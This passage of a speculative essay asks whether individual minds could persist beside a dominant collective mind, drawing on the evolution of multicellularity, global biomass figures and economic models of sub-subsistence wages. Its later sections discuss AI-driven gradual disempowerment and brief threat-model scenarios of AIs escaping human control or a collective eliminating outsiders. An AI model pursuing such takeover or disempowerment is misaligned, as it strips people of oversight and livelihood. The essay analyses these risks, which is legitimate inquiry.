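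In a *fraternal* transition, related organisms stay together and form a larger one, as when a cell divides and its daughters don't separate. In an *egalitarian* transition, unrelated organisms with different abilities join. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) contrasts the evolution of bodies with the egalitarian merger that produced the complex cells of animals, plants and fungi. In that merger, a bacterium came to live inside another microbe, and its descendants became mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy.

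A family of emulation copies would be a fraternal group, whereas an economist and a physicist who joined their brains would be an egalitarian one. The biological record suggests that relatives join far more often. Ratcliff (2026), in *Evolutionary Transitions to Multicellularity*, counts at least 45 separate origins of multicellularity among organisms with complex cells, plus others among bacteria and archaea, another large group of single-celled microbes. All known complex cells, however, appear to descend from a single merger with the ancestor of mitochondria. The event was rare, but every animal and plant depends on it.

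Ratcliff describes three problems that cells must overcome to become an organism. They have to form groups, the groups have to reproduce as groups so that natural selection can act on them, and the cells have to take on different jobs. Forming groups is easy, and took between 100 and 750 generations in laboratory experiments with yeast, algae and bacteria. Group reproduction seems harder because a group needs a life cycle before evolution can improve one, but physical forces can supply the first. A flood may scatter cells that then found new groups, or a cluster may break under its own internal pressure. For new jobs, cells often reuse old genes. In the green alga *Volvox*, a gene that keeps some cells from reproducing evolved from one involved in responses to stress.

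Even so, complex multicellular organisms, such as animals and land plants, arose in only five lineages. Ratcliff treats why there were so few as an open question. If minds followed the same pattern, groups of similar minds would form readily, but few of those groups would become a single well-organised mind.

Leaving a group can also become harder over time. Libby and Ratcliff, in *Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity*, propose that cells evolve traits that entrench them in group life. A trait that helps a cell inside a cluster may harm it outside, so each such trait makes a return to solitary life less likely. A human liver cell, for example, can no longer survive on its own in the wild. Sandberg expected something similar of closely joined minds, whose units might rely on each other for so many mental processes that the link would have to be permanent.

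### Kinship, policing and cancer

Evolution can favour a cell that gives up its own reproduction if this helps enough relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed the condition as

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. Suppose helping costs one offspring and gives a neighbour three. Among identical cells *r* is 1, so the help pays. Among half-siblings *r* is a quarter, so the helper's genes gain 0.75 and lose 1.

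Most animals and plants keep *r* close to 1 by starting each generation from a single cell. This *bottleneck*, as biologists call it, makes nearly all the cells of a new body genetically identical, so a skin cell that dies on schedule to form the skin's protective outer layer loses nothing in evolutionary terms. Keeping *r* high is harder in groups that form when separate cells gather. When food runs out, thousands of cells of the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* crawl together, and about a fifth of them die to build a stalk that lifts the others up as spores. If the cells come from different strains, one strain can gain by contributing less than its share to the stalk.

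Shulman's superorganisms would have a bottleneck too, because they would restart their workers from one tested template. The human body, which keeps tens of trillions of cells together, strongly supports his claim that such groups could grow large without falling apart. But a bottleneck also destroys knowledge, since a child inherits nothing that its parents' brain cells learned. Hanson expected superorganisms to have a similar difficulty with experienced workers.

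Where relatedness is lower, groups often need *policing*, in which some members stop others from reproducing at the group's expense. A honeybee worker can't mate, but it can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. The queen mates with many males, so most workers in a hive are half-sisters. On average, a worker shares a quarter of its genes with the queen's sons and only an eighth with a half-sister's sons. It therefore passes on more of its genes by destroying other workers' eggs. Honeybee workers do eat these eggs, so very few males in a normal hive are the sons of workers.

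Bodies need policing even though their cells start as genetic copies of one fertilised egg. Cells mutate as they divide, and a mutation that makes a cell divide faster helps it outcompete its neighbours but harms the body. Animals have genes that stop damaged cells from dividing or make them kill themselves, and immune cells that attack abnormal ones. Cancer develops when these defences fail. It causes about one in six human deaths, even though a person's cells have only one lifetime to diverge. In a collective of copied minds, the members' values would drift in a similar way, so the collective could not rely on their initial loyalty alone.

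The danger does not necessarily grow with the size of the group. Elephants have far more cells than people but not correspondingly more cancer, perhaps because they carry about 20 copies of a gene that makes damaged cells self-destruct. Humans have one copy in each set of chromosomes. Most cancers die with the body they grow in, but a few can spread to other bodies. One began in a dog several thousand years ago and still spreads between dogs during mating. In Sandberg's terms, it is a selfish unit that outlived its collective by becoming a parasite of other collectives.

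Biologists call members that take a group's benefits without contributing *cheats*, and usually treat them as an obstacle to merging. Veit (2026), in *Evolution of Multicellularity*, argues that they may instead have been key to it. In an experiment he cites, Hammerschmidt and colleagues studied bacteria that make glue and form mats on the surface of a liquid, where there is more oxygen. Mutants that make no glue ride on the mat and multiply until it sinks. But they can also swim away, and some of their descendants regain the ability to make glue and found new mats. The cheats then do for the mat roughly what eggs do for an animal. When the researchers let mats reproduce this way, some evolved a genetic switch between the two kinds of cell, but none did when the researchers removed the cheats in every generation. A collective mind might similarly benefit from units that break away, provided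 they eventually start new collectives.

### Yeast that evolved into clusters

Most mergers in nature happened too long ago for anyone to observe, so researchers have tried to produce one in the laboratory. Baker's yeast normally lives as single cells. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* explains that a single mutation, the loss of the gene *ACE2*, makes new cells stay attached to their mothers, forming branching clusters shaped like snowflakes. These can evolve from single cells in as little as seven days. When a cluster becomes too crowded, a branch snaps off and starts a new one. Because of the clusters' shape, each branch grows from one cell at its base, and this bottleneck usually keeps clusters genetically uniform without any policing.

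In 2018 Ozan Bozdag and colleagues started a long-term experiment with this yeast. Every day they let the clusters grow, then let them sink through liquid and kept only the fastest to sink. Larger clusters sink faster, so the procedure selected for both size and growth. *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment* (Tong, Datta and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first 1,000 days, or about 5,000 generations, in five populations that could use oxygen and five that could not.

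| | Five populations without the use of oxygen | Five populations able to use oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in cluster size by day 600 | About 20,000-fold | About sixfold |
| Visible to the naked eye | Yes, eventually in all five | No |
| Genome doubled by day 100 | All five | All five |

The difference arose because oxygen does not travel far into a cluster, so in populations that used it, cells in the middle of a large cluster would have received too little. Populations that never used oxygen did not face this limit, but they still had to keep large clusters from breaking. According to *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, their cells packed less densely, the bonds between mother and daughter cells became larger and stronger, and the branches became entangled, so that a cluster could break only if many bonds broke at once. These changes took 400 to 600 daily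 rounds and made the clusters about 10,000 times tougher.

The doubling of the genome was unexpected because yeast cells with four sets of chromosomes are normally unstable and soon go back to two. In this experiment, they took over all ten populations and persisted for more than 950 days. Tong and colleagues found the reason by engineering such cells, which were larger and longer and so formed larger clusters. When these clusters competed with ordinary ones, their share rose from 53% to 82% in three days.

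They then reversed the selection by taking yeast from day 1,000 and growing 40 populations for 70 days on a solid surface, where small groups do better. Most evolved smaller clusters, 22 lost some of their extra DNA, and nine returned to roughly the original amount. So large size was still reversible after 5,000 generations, and the yeast had kept its doubled genome mainly because the daily selection continued to favour it.

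The experiment has continued since then, and Bozdag puts its length at more than 1,500 days and 7,500 generations. Related work has found that large size can solve some of the problems it creates. In *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* (2025), large clusters changed the density of the surrounding liquid as they fed, creating currents that carried nutrients to their cells. The clusters had not evolved any special traits for this.

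Snowflake yeast is good evidence that copies can form a larger unit quickly and with little internal conflict. It is much weaker evidence on whether merged organisms win when nobody is selecting them, because the researchers discarded the slow-sinking yeast every day. The clusters also have no division of labour, so they are closer to a group of cooperating copies than to a collective mind. However, clusters can do well without selection for size. In *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity*, researchers mixed clusters with single cells and regrew the mixtures for more than 100 generations. When both kinds had lost a gene that helps control the timing of cell division, the clusters' share of the mixture grew.

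### Single cells that survived beside clusters

In the early experiments with baker's yeast, snowflake clusters displaced the single cells entirely. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* describes the same test on a dairy yeast whose lineage split from that of baker's yeast about 100 million years ago. Every day for 60 days, the researchers let ten populations sink for seven minutes and kept the bottom 6.7% of the liquid. Clusters appeared in all ten populations within ten days, but single cells also persisted in all ten.

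Clusters of the dairy yeast stick loosely to one another, forming clumps that sink even faster and carry down single cells caught among them. The single cells grow faster than the clusters because they avoid the drawbacks of living in one, so they recover their numbers before the next round. Sandberg predicted that some individuals would survive by exploiting a collective, and these cells do. They can do so only because the clumps take in outside cells. Baker's yeast clusters don't stick together in this way, so they couldn't carry single cells down.

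A mathematical model explains more generally when single cells and groups of cells both survive. *Direct benefits are not necessary for the evolution of multicellularity* (Jorge, Staps and colleagues, 2026) assumes that cells in groups always grow more slowly than single cells in the same place. If there is only one place to live, the groups die out. But groups may use space differently, for instance because they are better at sinking or clinging to surfaces.

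In one example, single cells grow at a rate of 15 on a rich surface and 5 in the poorer liquid below it, while cells in groups grow at 12 and 4. Half of the single cells live in each place, so their average rate is 10. If 90% of the groups live on the surface, their average is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 4, or 11.2. The groups grow faster overall despite growing more slowly in both places. With these numbers, they can spread if more than 75% of them live on the surface. In other cases, groups succeed by going where they compete with few single cells, even if conditions there are worse.

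Once established, groups sometimes replaced the single cells and sometimes lived beside them indefinitely, depending on how fast each type grew in each place and how it moved between places. The model suggests that either merged or separate minds could succeed without the other kind dying out. But a mind that depended on exactly the same resources as a more efficient collective would be like slower-growing cells that share their only habitat with faster-growing ones.

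### How many there are

Bacteria certainly outnumber human cells. Flemming and Wuertz (2019), in *Bacteria and archaea on Earth and their abundance in biofilms*, estimated that there are about 1.2 × 10³⁰ bacteria and archaea. As a rough check, Bar-On and colleagues (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated that bacteria contain about 70 gigatons of carbon, or 7 × 10¹⁶ grams. If a typical cell contains a few tens of femtograms of carbon (a femtogram is 10⁻¹⁵ grams), there are between one and a few times 10³⁰ bacteria. Eight billion people have about 2.4 × 10²³ cells, so there are roughly five million bacteria and archaea for every human cell on Earth.

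The human body contains nearly equal numbers of bacteria and human cells. In *Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells*, Sender, Fuchs and Milo (2016) found about 38 trillion bacteria and 30 trillion human cells in a 70-kilogram man, a ratio of about 1.3 to one. The bacteria weigh about 0.2 kilograms. *All That Glitters Ain’t Gold* traces the older claim of a ten-to-one ratio to a rough calculation from the 1970s, which assumed that bacteria were equally dense throughout the gut, although most of them live in the colon.

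Even this ratio depends on which cells are counted. About 90% of human cells belong to the blood and blood-forming tissue, and most of those are red blood cells, which have no nucleus. Without that 90%, three trillion human cells would remain, and bacteria would outnumber them by nearly 13 to one.

Together, organisms with many cells outweigh single-celled ones. Bar-On and colleagues measured life in gigatons of carbon, which excludes water and so makes a jellyfish and a tree easier to compare.

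| Group | Gigatons of carbon |
|---|---|
| Plants | 450 |
| Bacteria | 70 |
| Fungi | 12 |
| Archaea | 7 |
| Protists (mostly single-celled organisms with complex cells) | 4 |
| Animals | 2 |

Plants, nearly all of which are multicellular, hold about four-fifths of the roughly 550 gigatons of carbon in Earth's biomass. But much of plant biomass is wood, and most cells in wood are dead. *The Woody Planet* attributes 70% of plant biomass to the stems and trunks of trees, which would leave 135 gigatons for everything else, still more than bacteria have. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* treats 90% of plant carbon as non-living wood, which would leave only 45 gigatons, less than bacteria have. Both percentages are rough, so it is unclear whether plants or bacteria have more living matter.

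*The sizes of life* finds that biomass peaks among both the smallest and the largest organisms. Large organisms have therefore not crowded out the smallest ones, at least by weight.

Insects allow a second test of Sandberg's claim. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, combined measurements from about 500 sites around the world to estimate that soil contains about 10¹⁹ arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and mites. About 95% of these are mites and springtails, which don't form colonies like those of ants. Ants and termites are therefore at most 5% of the individuals, but termites make up about 40% of the biomass and ants about 10%.

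The figure for ants agrees with an independent count. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, review work by Schultheiss and colleagues, who scaled up ant counts from more than 26,800 square metres of leaf litter and estimated that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, containing 12 million tons of carbon. Carbon is about half of an insect's dry weight, so the ants would weigh about 24 million tons dry, close to the 20 million that Rosenberg and colleagues' percentages imply. Both totals are uncertain, and the numbers of social insects vary widely from place to place. *Social Insects Dominate Eastern US Temperate Hardwood Forest Macroinvertebrate Communities* reports that ants were nearly ten times as abundant as other invertebrates at a site in Florida, while a site in Connecticut had no termites.

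Sandberg was therefore right about numbers of individuals. His claim that unmerged life also does quite well by biomass has held up less well. Bacteria still amount to tens of gigatons, but multicellular plants amount to several times as much if wood is included, and insect colonies make up a far larger share of soil life by weight than by number.

His claim about species is harder to test, because nobody knows how many kinds of microbe exist. *Biodiversity restated* cites a range of a million to 10²³ for bacteria and archaea. At the low end, there would probably be fewer kinds of microbe than of animal, and near the high end microbes would make up practically all species. Biologists also define bacterial species differently, since bacteria don't need to mate to reproduce.

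Control of the environment is the measure closest to what people fear from a collective mind. One way to gauge it is to multiply something's weight by the distance it moves. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* estimates that bacteria and similar microbes weigh about 200 gigatons with their water, but actively move much less than 50 gigaton-kilometres a year. The figure for passenger vehicles is about 40,000, roughly the same as for all living things moving by their own efforts. But this measure leaves out the largest change any organism has made to the planet, which began more than two billion years ago when photosynthetic bacteria started to fill the atmosphere with oxygen. They did so without purpose, whereas people can decide to build a dam or clear a forest.

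| Measure | Leader |
|---|---|
| Number of cells | Bacteria, by a factor of millions over human cells |
| Biomass with wood | Plants |
| Biomass without wood | Plants or bacteria, depending on how much wood one subtracts |
| Number of species | Unknown, but possibly microbes by an enormous margin |
| Weight among soil arthropods | Ants and termites, with about half |
| Deliberate control of the environment | Humans |
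| Persistence | Bacteria, which have existed for about 3.5 billion years |

Bacteria do badly on control, the measure that bears on whether individuals would rule the future. But they have the best record of any organism for persistence, which matters most if the question is only whether individuals would still exist.

### Whether minds could survive as bacteria do

Many bacteria live less separately than the analogy assumes. They form *biofilms*, layers of cells embedded in a slime they make together, where they share nutrients and protection. Flemming and Wuertz estimated that 40% to 80% of all bacteria and archaea live this way. The others still number at least 2 × 10²⁹, so counting only the cells that live alone would not change which organisms are most numerous. But the success of bacteria is only partly evidence that living apart works.

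Bacteria also exchange genes without merging, even with distantly related species. A gene that protects against an antibiotic can spread through a hospital's bacteria much faster than any of them could evolve it separately. Because they form biofilms and exchange genes, bacteria are more like distinct agents that trade and cooperate than like isolated ones. This helps the case for separate minds, although not for minds that isolate themselves.

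Fast reproduction is a common explanation for the persistence of bacteria, but it doesn't apply to many microbes. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, can divide every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, and a fast-growing population can adapt to a new threat within days. But more than half of all bacteria and archaea live deep underground or beneath the seabed, according to Flemming and Wuertz's figures. Food is scarce there, and a cell may take years or even centuries to divide. These microbes are protected because no large body can live in a pore in the rock on so little energy.

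Human-like minds might lack both advantages. An emulation could copy itself quickly, but so could the collective, which might also own more hardware. Separate minds would need the same computers and electricity as the collective's units, unless they found economic niches that the collective could not fill or did not want. A bacterium takes up roughly a billionth of a billionth of the space of a large animal, whereas an emulation outside a collective would be about as large as one of the units inside it. The emulation would be more like a single yeast cell beside a cluster, and single yeast cells have survived in some experiments and vanished in others.

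Bacteria also survive as lineages, not as individuals. In a population of constant size, on average only one of a dividing cell's two daughters lives to divide again, so half of all new cells die before dividing. If separate minds lived like this, half of them would end before copying themselves. Hanson's subsistence economy might allow such a life, and some people would accept it. But a person who hopes to go on living herself would get little reassurance from knowing that somebody like her will exist. Her descendants also might not resemble her, since bacteria have persisted partly by changing.

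Evolution does not plan, and trees had no way to coordinate an attempt to remove bacteria. A collective mind could decide that separate minds were a threat or a waste of resources and act before they had time to adapt. Human history suggests how much difference planning makes. Health workers eradicated smallpox by 1980 and rinderpest, a cattle disease, by 2011. Vaccines could stop the viruses that caused both diseases, and neither virus could persist for long in other kinds of host. But nobody has eradicated a bacterial disease, despite some eighty years of widespread antibiotic use. People also depend on bacteria to digest food and keep soil fertile, so they have good reasons not to try to remove them all. Separate minds would be safest if they were similarly hard to reach or useful to the collective.

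The animals most like the dominant species are a closer comparison, because they compete with it for the same things. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Researchers still dispute how much of this was due to competition, climate or small numbers. The two groups also interbred, so people outside Africa carry about 2% Neanderthal DNA. No other human species survives today. Among mammals, Bar-On and colleagues estimate that humans account for 0.06 gigatons of carbon, livestock for 0.1, and all wild mammals together for 0.007, or about 4% of the total. Bacteria have done well beside humans, but large mammals have mostly survived as livestock or in small remnant populations. The humans who displaced them were separate agents who cooperated by talking, so their dominance is evidence of what coordination can do,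 whether or not minds merge.

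## How individuals could survive beside a dominant collective

By weight, cattle and pigs have survived human dominance far better than wild mammals have, but hardly anyone would want to live as they do. Survival can mean three different things. *Existence* requires only that some minds remain outside the collective. *A decent life* also requires enough resources and security for them to pursue their own aims. *Influence over the future* requires that their wishes affect what happens to the world as a whole. A pig on a factory farm has only existence, while a comfortable pensioner who ignores politics has a decent life but very little influence.

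Suppose a collective mind already controls most of the world's wealth and power. Separate minds could try to live by trade, rely on the law, stay out of its way, make themselves worth keeping, live on what it can spare, move far away, or join it for part of the time.

### Trade

Someone who is worse at everything can still gain by trading. Suppose that in an hour the collective can make 100 units of good A or 100 of good B, while an individual can make 1 A or 2 B. The collective gives up 1 A for each B it makes, but the individual gives up only half an A. She therefore has a *comparative advantage* in B, and both sides gain if she trades each B for between 0.5 and 1 A.

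| Price of one B | What she earns in an hour | What the collective saves by buying her 2 B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 A | 1 A | 1 A |
| 0.75 A | 1.5 A | 0.5 A |
| 1 A | 2 A | Nothing |

She can never earn more than 2 A an hour, because above that price the collective would make its own B. Suppose the land and energy she needs to stay alive cost 3 A for every hour she works, because the collective could use them to make that much. She would fall short by at least 1 A an hour. She would still have a comparative advantage and could find work, but she would starve because her pay wouldn't cover what she needs to live.

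Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the same point about human workers. It uses a standard model in which output is *T* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ, where *T* is technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital, *W* is land, and the exponents sum to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. If AIs can do any job, building more of them increases *L*. AIs can also build more capital, but not more land. If labour and capital both grow *n*-fold while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by *n*⁻ᶜ. If *c* is 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves the wage.

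Better technology can more than make up for this, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In a purely human economy, wages below subsistence would eventually kill enough workers to push wages up again. AIs that need less energy than people would remove that floor under wages. Epoch AI guesses there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century.

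Horses are a partial precedent. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. There were still jobs a horse could do, but the work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

### Property and law

On these numbers, an individual who owns the land she lives on is much better off. She pays no rent, so she can spend everything she earns from trade. If she owns twice as much land as she needs, she can rent half of it to the collective for 3 A and stop working. But then she depends on the collective to respect her ownership when it could take the land.

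Hanson hoped that powerful minds would use the same law with weaker ones as they used among themselves. This is most plausible in a world with several collectives, or with one whose units still own things separately. Each owner would rely on contracts and courts, so if one seized a weak owner's land, the others would have reason to fear for their own property. Honoring old claims would also cost little to anyone who had grown enormously rich. But a single, fully merged mind would have no equals to reassure, and nobody could make it obey the law.

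Protection could also wear away without anyone deciding to remove it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) made this case about AI in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the process they describe could follow whenever something more productive replaces people. They argue that society serves human interests partly because it runs on human work and decisions. As AIs take over both, people gradually lose influence, even if no AI is trying to seize power. In Jedlička's (2026) summary of the process, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, people would lose their jobs and their part in economic decisions, AI-made content would reshape culture and might exploit their weaknesses, and an efficient bureaucracy run by AI would leave them no democratic way to take part. Losses in one area would make it harder to resist losses in the others.

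David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, made a historical version of the argument in an interview with Robert Wiblin, saying that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them power built stronger armies and economies, not because rulers became more enlightened.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that people who lose their wages can still own capital, which AIs could invest for them. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do, competition among them may push their wages down to the price of their computing power, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson therefore expects a few people to end up with most of the power, rather than everyone losing it. He guesses that everyone losing power in a world where AIs reliably do what people want is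 about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AIs that don't do what people want. He adds that people could watch a gradual process unfold and respond to it with help from AI.

His reply is less reassuring about a collective mind, because the reply works best if the productive machines belong to somebody and have no wealth of their own. A collective mind would be an owner with its own goals. Individuals with a share in its income might do very well, but others would get nothing from its success.

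Formal ownership may also give little control. British tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, but he cannot decide how to spend it. This example partly supports Davidson, because English kings noticed that they were losing their powers. But Charles I and James II still failed to stop it. Charles fought a civil war over his powers and was executed, and James lost his throne.

People also depend more on their property when wages disappear. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but somebody who lives entirely on investments may never recover from a single confiscation. The loss could also be legal. If a government taxed land at its full rental value, the individual in the trading example would owe 3 A an hour on the plot she needs to survive, but she earns at most 2 A.

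Jedlička objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition, although people have often organised against technologies or changed how others used them. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that the slide is inevitable. However, resistance depends on timing. A strike works only while somebody needs the strikers, so people would have to secure their rights before the collective could do without them.

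Separate minds' expectations could also weaken their position. Jedlička gives the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will. Separate minds who expected the law to stop protecting them might similarly sell their land or join the collective while they could still get good terms. Each departure would leave fewer people with a stake in the law, which could help cause the loss of protection they expected.

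### Staying out of the way

An individual without rights might still survive if removing her were more trouble than it was worth. A collective that weighed only its own costs and benefits would remove her if

*R* + *D* > *C* + *V*

where *R* is the value of the resources she uses, *D* the danger she poses, *C* the cost of removing her and *V* whatever she is worth to the collective. In the trading example, she occupies land worth 3 A an hour and saves the collective at most 1 A by selling it B. Even if she is harmless, removal pays once it costs less than 2 A for each hour she would otherwise have worked.

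Even a very rich collective might bother with such small amounts, because the formula depends on how her resources compare with those needed to remove her, not with the collective's wealth. A more capable collective might also need fewer resources to remove her. *D* could be large for a single person if technology allowed her to build a dangerous weapon or start a rival collective.

The calculation assumes that the collective thinks about individuals at all. In *Re: Borg... sounds Swedish*, a follow-up to his post about the film, Sandberg (1997) expected a collective to find individuals as uninteresting as single cells. But he could imagine a friendly collective taking an interest in their lives. The easiest way for it to communicate with them would be to assimilate a few, which would also teach it much more about them, and it would have little need to keep those few permanently. In *We,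 Borg*, Sandberg considered that only other collectives might seem real to a collective, but he saw no particular reason why it could not appreciate the separate existence of individuals.

*Maybe we're already part of a hive mind*, a blog post inspired by the television series *Pluribus*, argues that a collective would scarcely notice the individuals outside it. In the series, a virus joins almost everyone into a friendly hive mind, which talks to the few people who are immune. The post considers such conversations unlikely, because a person doesn't notice if a dozen of her neurons take no part in her thinking. A real hive mind would attend to much larger events and to other hive minds, and would overlook individuals unless they were at some pivotal point.

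Sandberg's view is more plausible, because the comparison with neurons leaves out what the units of a collective could do. Unlike a neuron, a unit could recognise an individual, remember her and report her. According to the post itself, a hive mind would leave its members some freedom. They could deal with outsiders whom the collective as a whole never thought about, much as a clerk handles cases that no minister hears of.

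A dominant collective's indifference would offer separate minds little protection. People who build a car park kill creatures living in the soil without hating them, and most never think about them. Being overlooked protects bacteria deep underground because nobody wants the space they occupy. Separate minds would likewise need to find places and energy sources that the collective didn't want, and to remain harmless.

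Individuals might at least be safe from forced assimilation. In another message from the same discussion, Sandberg suggested that a real collective might be very cautious about taking in new units, since a newcomer could carry a computer virus or a harmful idea, or upset its internal structure. Sandberg also thought that unwilling units might be more trouble than their extra mental capacity was worth. But a collective that didn't care about dissenters' skills could wipe their minds and use them as standard drones. It might also decide to kill them to prevent infection.

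### Being worth keeping

The trading example assumes that the collective doesn't care who makes its B. If it valued B made by a separate mind at 2 A each, the individual could earn up to 4 A an hour and stay alive. Epoch AI mentions a similar possibility, that some customers may always prefer to hire humans. A collective could share that preference, or it could value outsiders for a practical reason, such as wanting opinions from minds that don't make the same mistakes it does.

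The practical reason would protect only a few outsiders. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, then by the formula for correlated errors, ten outsiders are worth 5.3 independent opinions, and no number of them can be worth more than 10. A collective that wanted second opinions would gain almost nothing from the billionth outsider. It might keep a small and varied sample, as a seed bank keeps samples of crops.

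Individuals who are valuable for what they already know are in a weaker position, because the collective needs to learn it only once and might do so quickly by assimilating them temporarily. They would be safer if their value lay in what they had yet to discover, and if the collective could not get the same variety of discoveries by isolating some of its own units.

A collective that valued a few outsiders for their independent opinions would have a reason to limit what it taught them, because their opinions would be less independent if they absorbed its ideas. It might even withhold medicine and technology that would improve their lives.

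### Living on the surplus

A sufficiently rich collective could support individuals who gave it nothing in return. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A collective that used all of that could give ten billion people 10 kilowatts each, roughly what an average American uses, using about one part in four trillion of its energy. For similar reasons, Epoch AI is broadly optimistic about human welfare after wages collapse. People might live comfortably on investments, government welfare or charity, and welfare and charity seem especially promising if AIs continue to care about human well-being. Epoch AI also warns that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

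A collective could support individuals out of charity indefinitely only if they limited their numbers. Ten billion people whose numbers grew by 1% a year would need the Sun's whole output after about 2,900 years. Ten billion emulations with the same energy needs, doubling every month, would need it after three and a half years. A generous collective would therefore probably insist on controlling the number of individuals, who would lose control over one of the most important decisions in their lives, whether to reproduce.

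Competition would also put pressure on the donor. Suppose that two equally productive collectives reinvest everything they earn, except that one gives 1% of its wealth to individuals in every cycle. After about 460 cycles, it is a hundredth of its rival's size. Charity is therefore more dependable when a single collective has no rivals to fear, whereas law is more dependable when several powerful parties need it. Individuals could have both protections if the collectives agreed to share the burden of giving and checked that everyone paid.

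Individuals might also steal from the surplus, as Sandberg expected some to do. They would have to take less than the resources needed to stop them, and if a trick worked, others would copy it until the losses were worth preventing. A collective that had tolerated a few thieves might then act against everyone outside it.

### Distance

Individuals could also move to places the collective did not want. Sunlight weakens with the square of the distance from the Sun, so at a hundred times the Earth's distance it is 10,000 times fainter. Collecting 10 kilowatts there would take a perfectly efficient collector about the size of ten football pitches. A small settlement might be able to build one, but a collective with a better supply closer in might not find it worthwhile.

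Light-speed delay would make it hard for a collective to govern a distant settlement, but it could send a branch of itself. When someone in the mailing-list discussion imagined a creature as large as the universe, Sandberg pictured it with thoughts and sub-minds on different scales. Settlers might therefore deal only with a local part of the collective. That part could still be far more powerful than they were, and it might have different values from the part that had agreed to leave them alone.

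Running away gives only temporary safety from a faster pursuer. Settlers who leave at 10% of the speed of light with a 50-year head start would be five light years ahead when the pursuit begins. Pursuers travelling at 11% of the speed of light would catch them in 500 years, and pursuers at 20% would need only 50. If the collective is spreading in search of resources rather than chasing them, the settlers can keep their star until the collective wants it.

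They would also have to keep a whole civilisation working by themselves. Digital minds are much better suited to this than people with bodies, because they need not lose skills as the Tasmanians apparently did, and they would not need food, air or doctors on the way.

### Merging for part of the time

Someone who wanted the advantages of a collective without disappearing into it might join for a few hours and then leave. On the scales of Danaher and Petersen, a worker who merged only during office hours would still be quite separate. In Sandberg's playful example from *Star Trek*, Borg standing in their niches aboard ship might be using its fast network to become truly one, while those out working are less closely integrated.

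Sandberg thought that a person might be able to leave a fairly low-bandwidth network, although she might struggle to understand or remember what she had thought as part of it. He expected that a closer link might have to be permanent. The collective would also have a reason to discourage short visits, because it would have to coordinate its thinking again whenever somebody joined or left.

Someone who joined the collective might not want to leave, even if leaving were easy. Her values could change while she was merged, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether she had been persuaded or altered. She could try to protect herself by recording her wishes beforehand and asking an independent party to disconnect her on an agreed date, then let her decide after some time alone whether to rejoin. If she were an emulation, she could also leave a copy outside, which would preserve someone with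 her original values but would not rescue the copy that had joined.

Competition could also turn part-time membership into full-time membership. If people who merged for ten hours a day earned more than those who merged for eight, rents might rise until the pay for eight hours no longer covered them. Members then could not afford to leave, even though they would still have the right to.

One great advantage of reversible merging over the other routes is that it would give units a selfish reason to protect the property and rights of those outside, since they might one day live separately themselves. They would not have this reason if membership were permanent. Similarly, working people support pensions partly because they expect to grow old.

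### What individuals would have to do

Simply continuing to exist is the least demanding form of survival for individuals. They would need to use few resources, pose no threat, keep their numbers down, and spread out so that no single disaster could reach them all. Digital minds could also think slowly to save energy or store inactive copies in many places, though a copy that is never run would survive only as stored information.

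To live decently, individuals would need secure resources that did not depend on their wages. They would have to acquire these early, while others still needed their work. Owning land and energy would be safer than holding money, because rents could rise faster than savings. Individuals would also need courts that powerful parties used too, and some limit on their own population so that each still had enough. Those who merged part of the time would need a right to leave and an income afterwards.

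Influence is the hardest kind of survival to keep. Individuals would need something that the collective could not get elsewhere, or enough organised power to refuse its demands. Either could make them look dangerous, which would make the other kinds of survival less secure. They would do best to bargain over the rules before the collective became dominant. Davidson thinks the few people who lead the main states and AI companies could manage this, because so few would need to coordinate. At worst, he suggests, they could wait in bunkers or as uploads while AI delegates competed for them, and later take control of what the delegates had won. This plan depends entirely on the delegates remaining loyal, and it would not help people without delegates.

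Individuals also give up influence when they spend money on comfort. Suppose an individual's investments return 10% a year, the same rate at which the whole economy grows, and she spends enough of the return that her wealth grows by only 7%. After a century she is nearly 870 times richer, but her share of the world's wealth has fallen by about 94%. To keep her share, she would have to reinvest the entire return, leaving none of it to live on.

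## Would a merged future be a loss?

A society, like an individual investor, can succeed without living well, so people might have reason to regret a future in which collective minds outcompeted everyone else. Danaher and Petersen think the usual horror of the Borg is a mistake. They imagine a similar collective that comes to Earth and offers each person the choice of merging. They argue that accepting could be good for the people who did so, but they don't claim that a merged society would be the best future or the only good one.

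### Openness to other values

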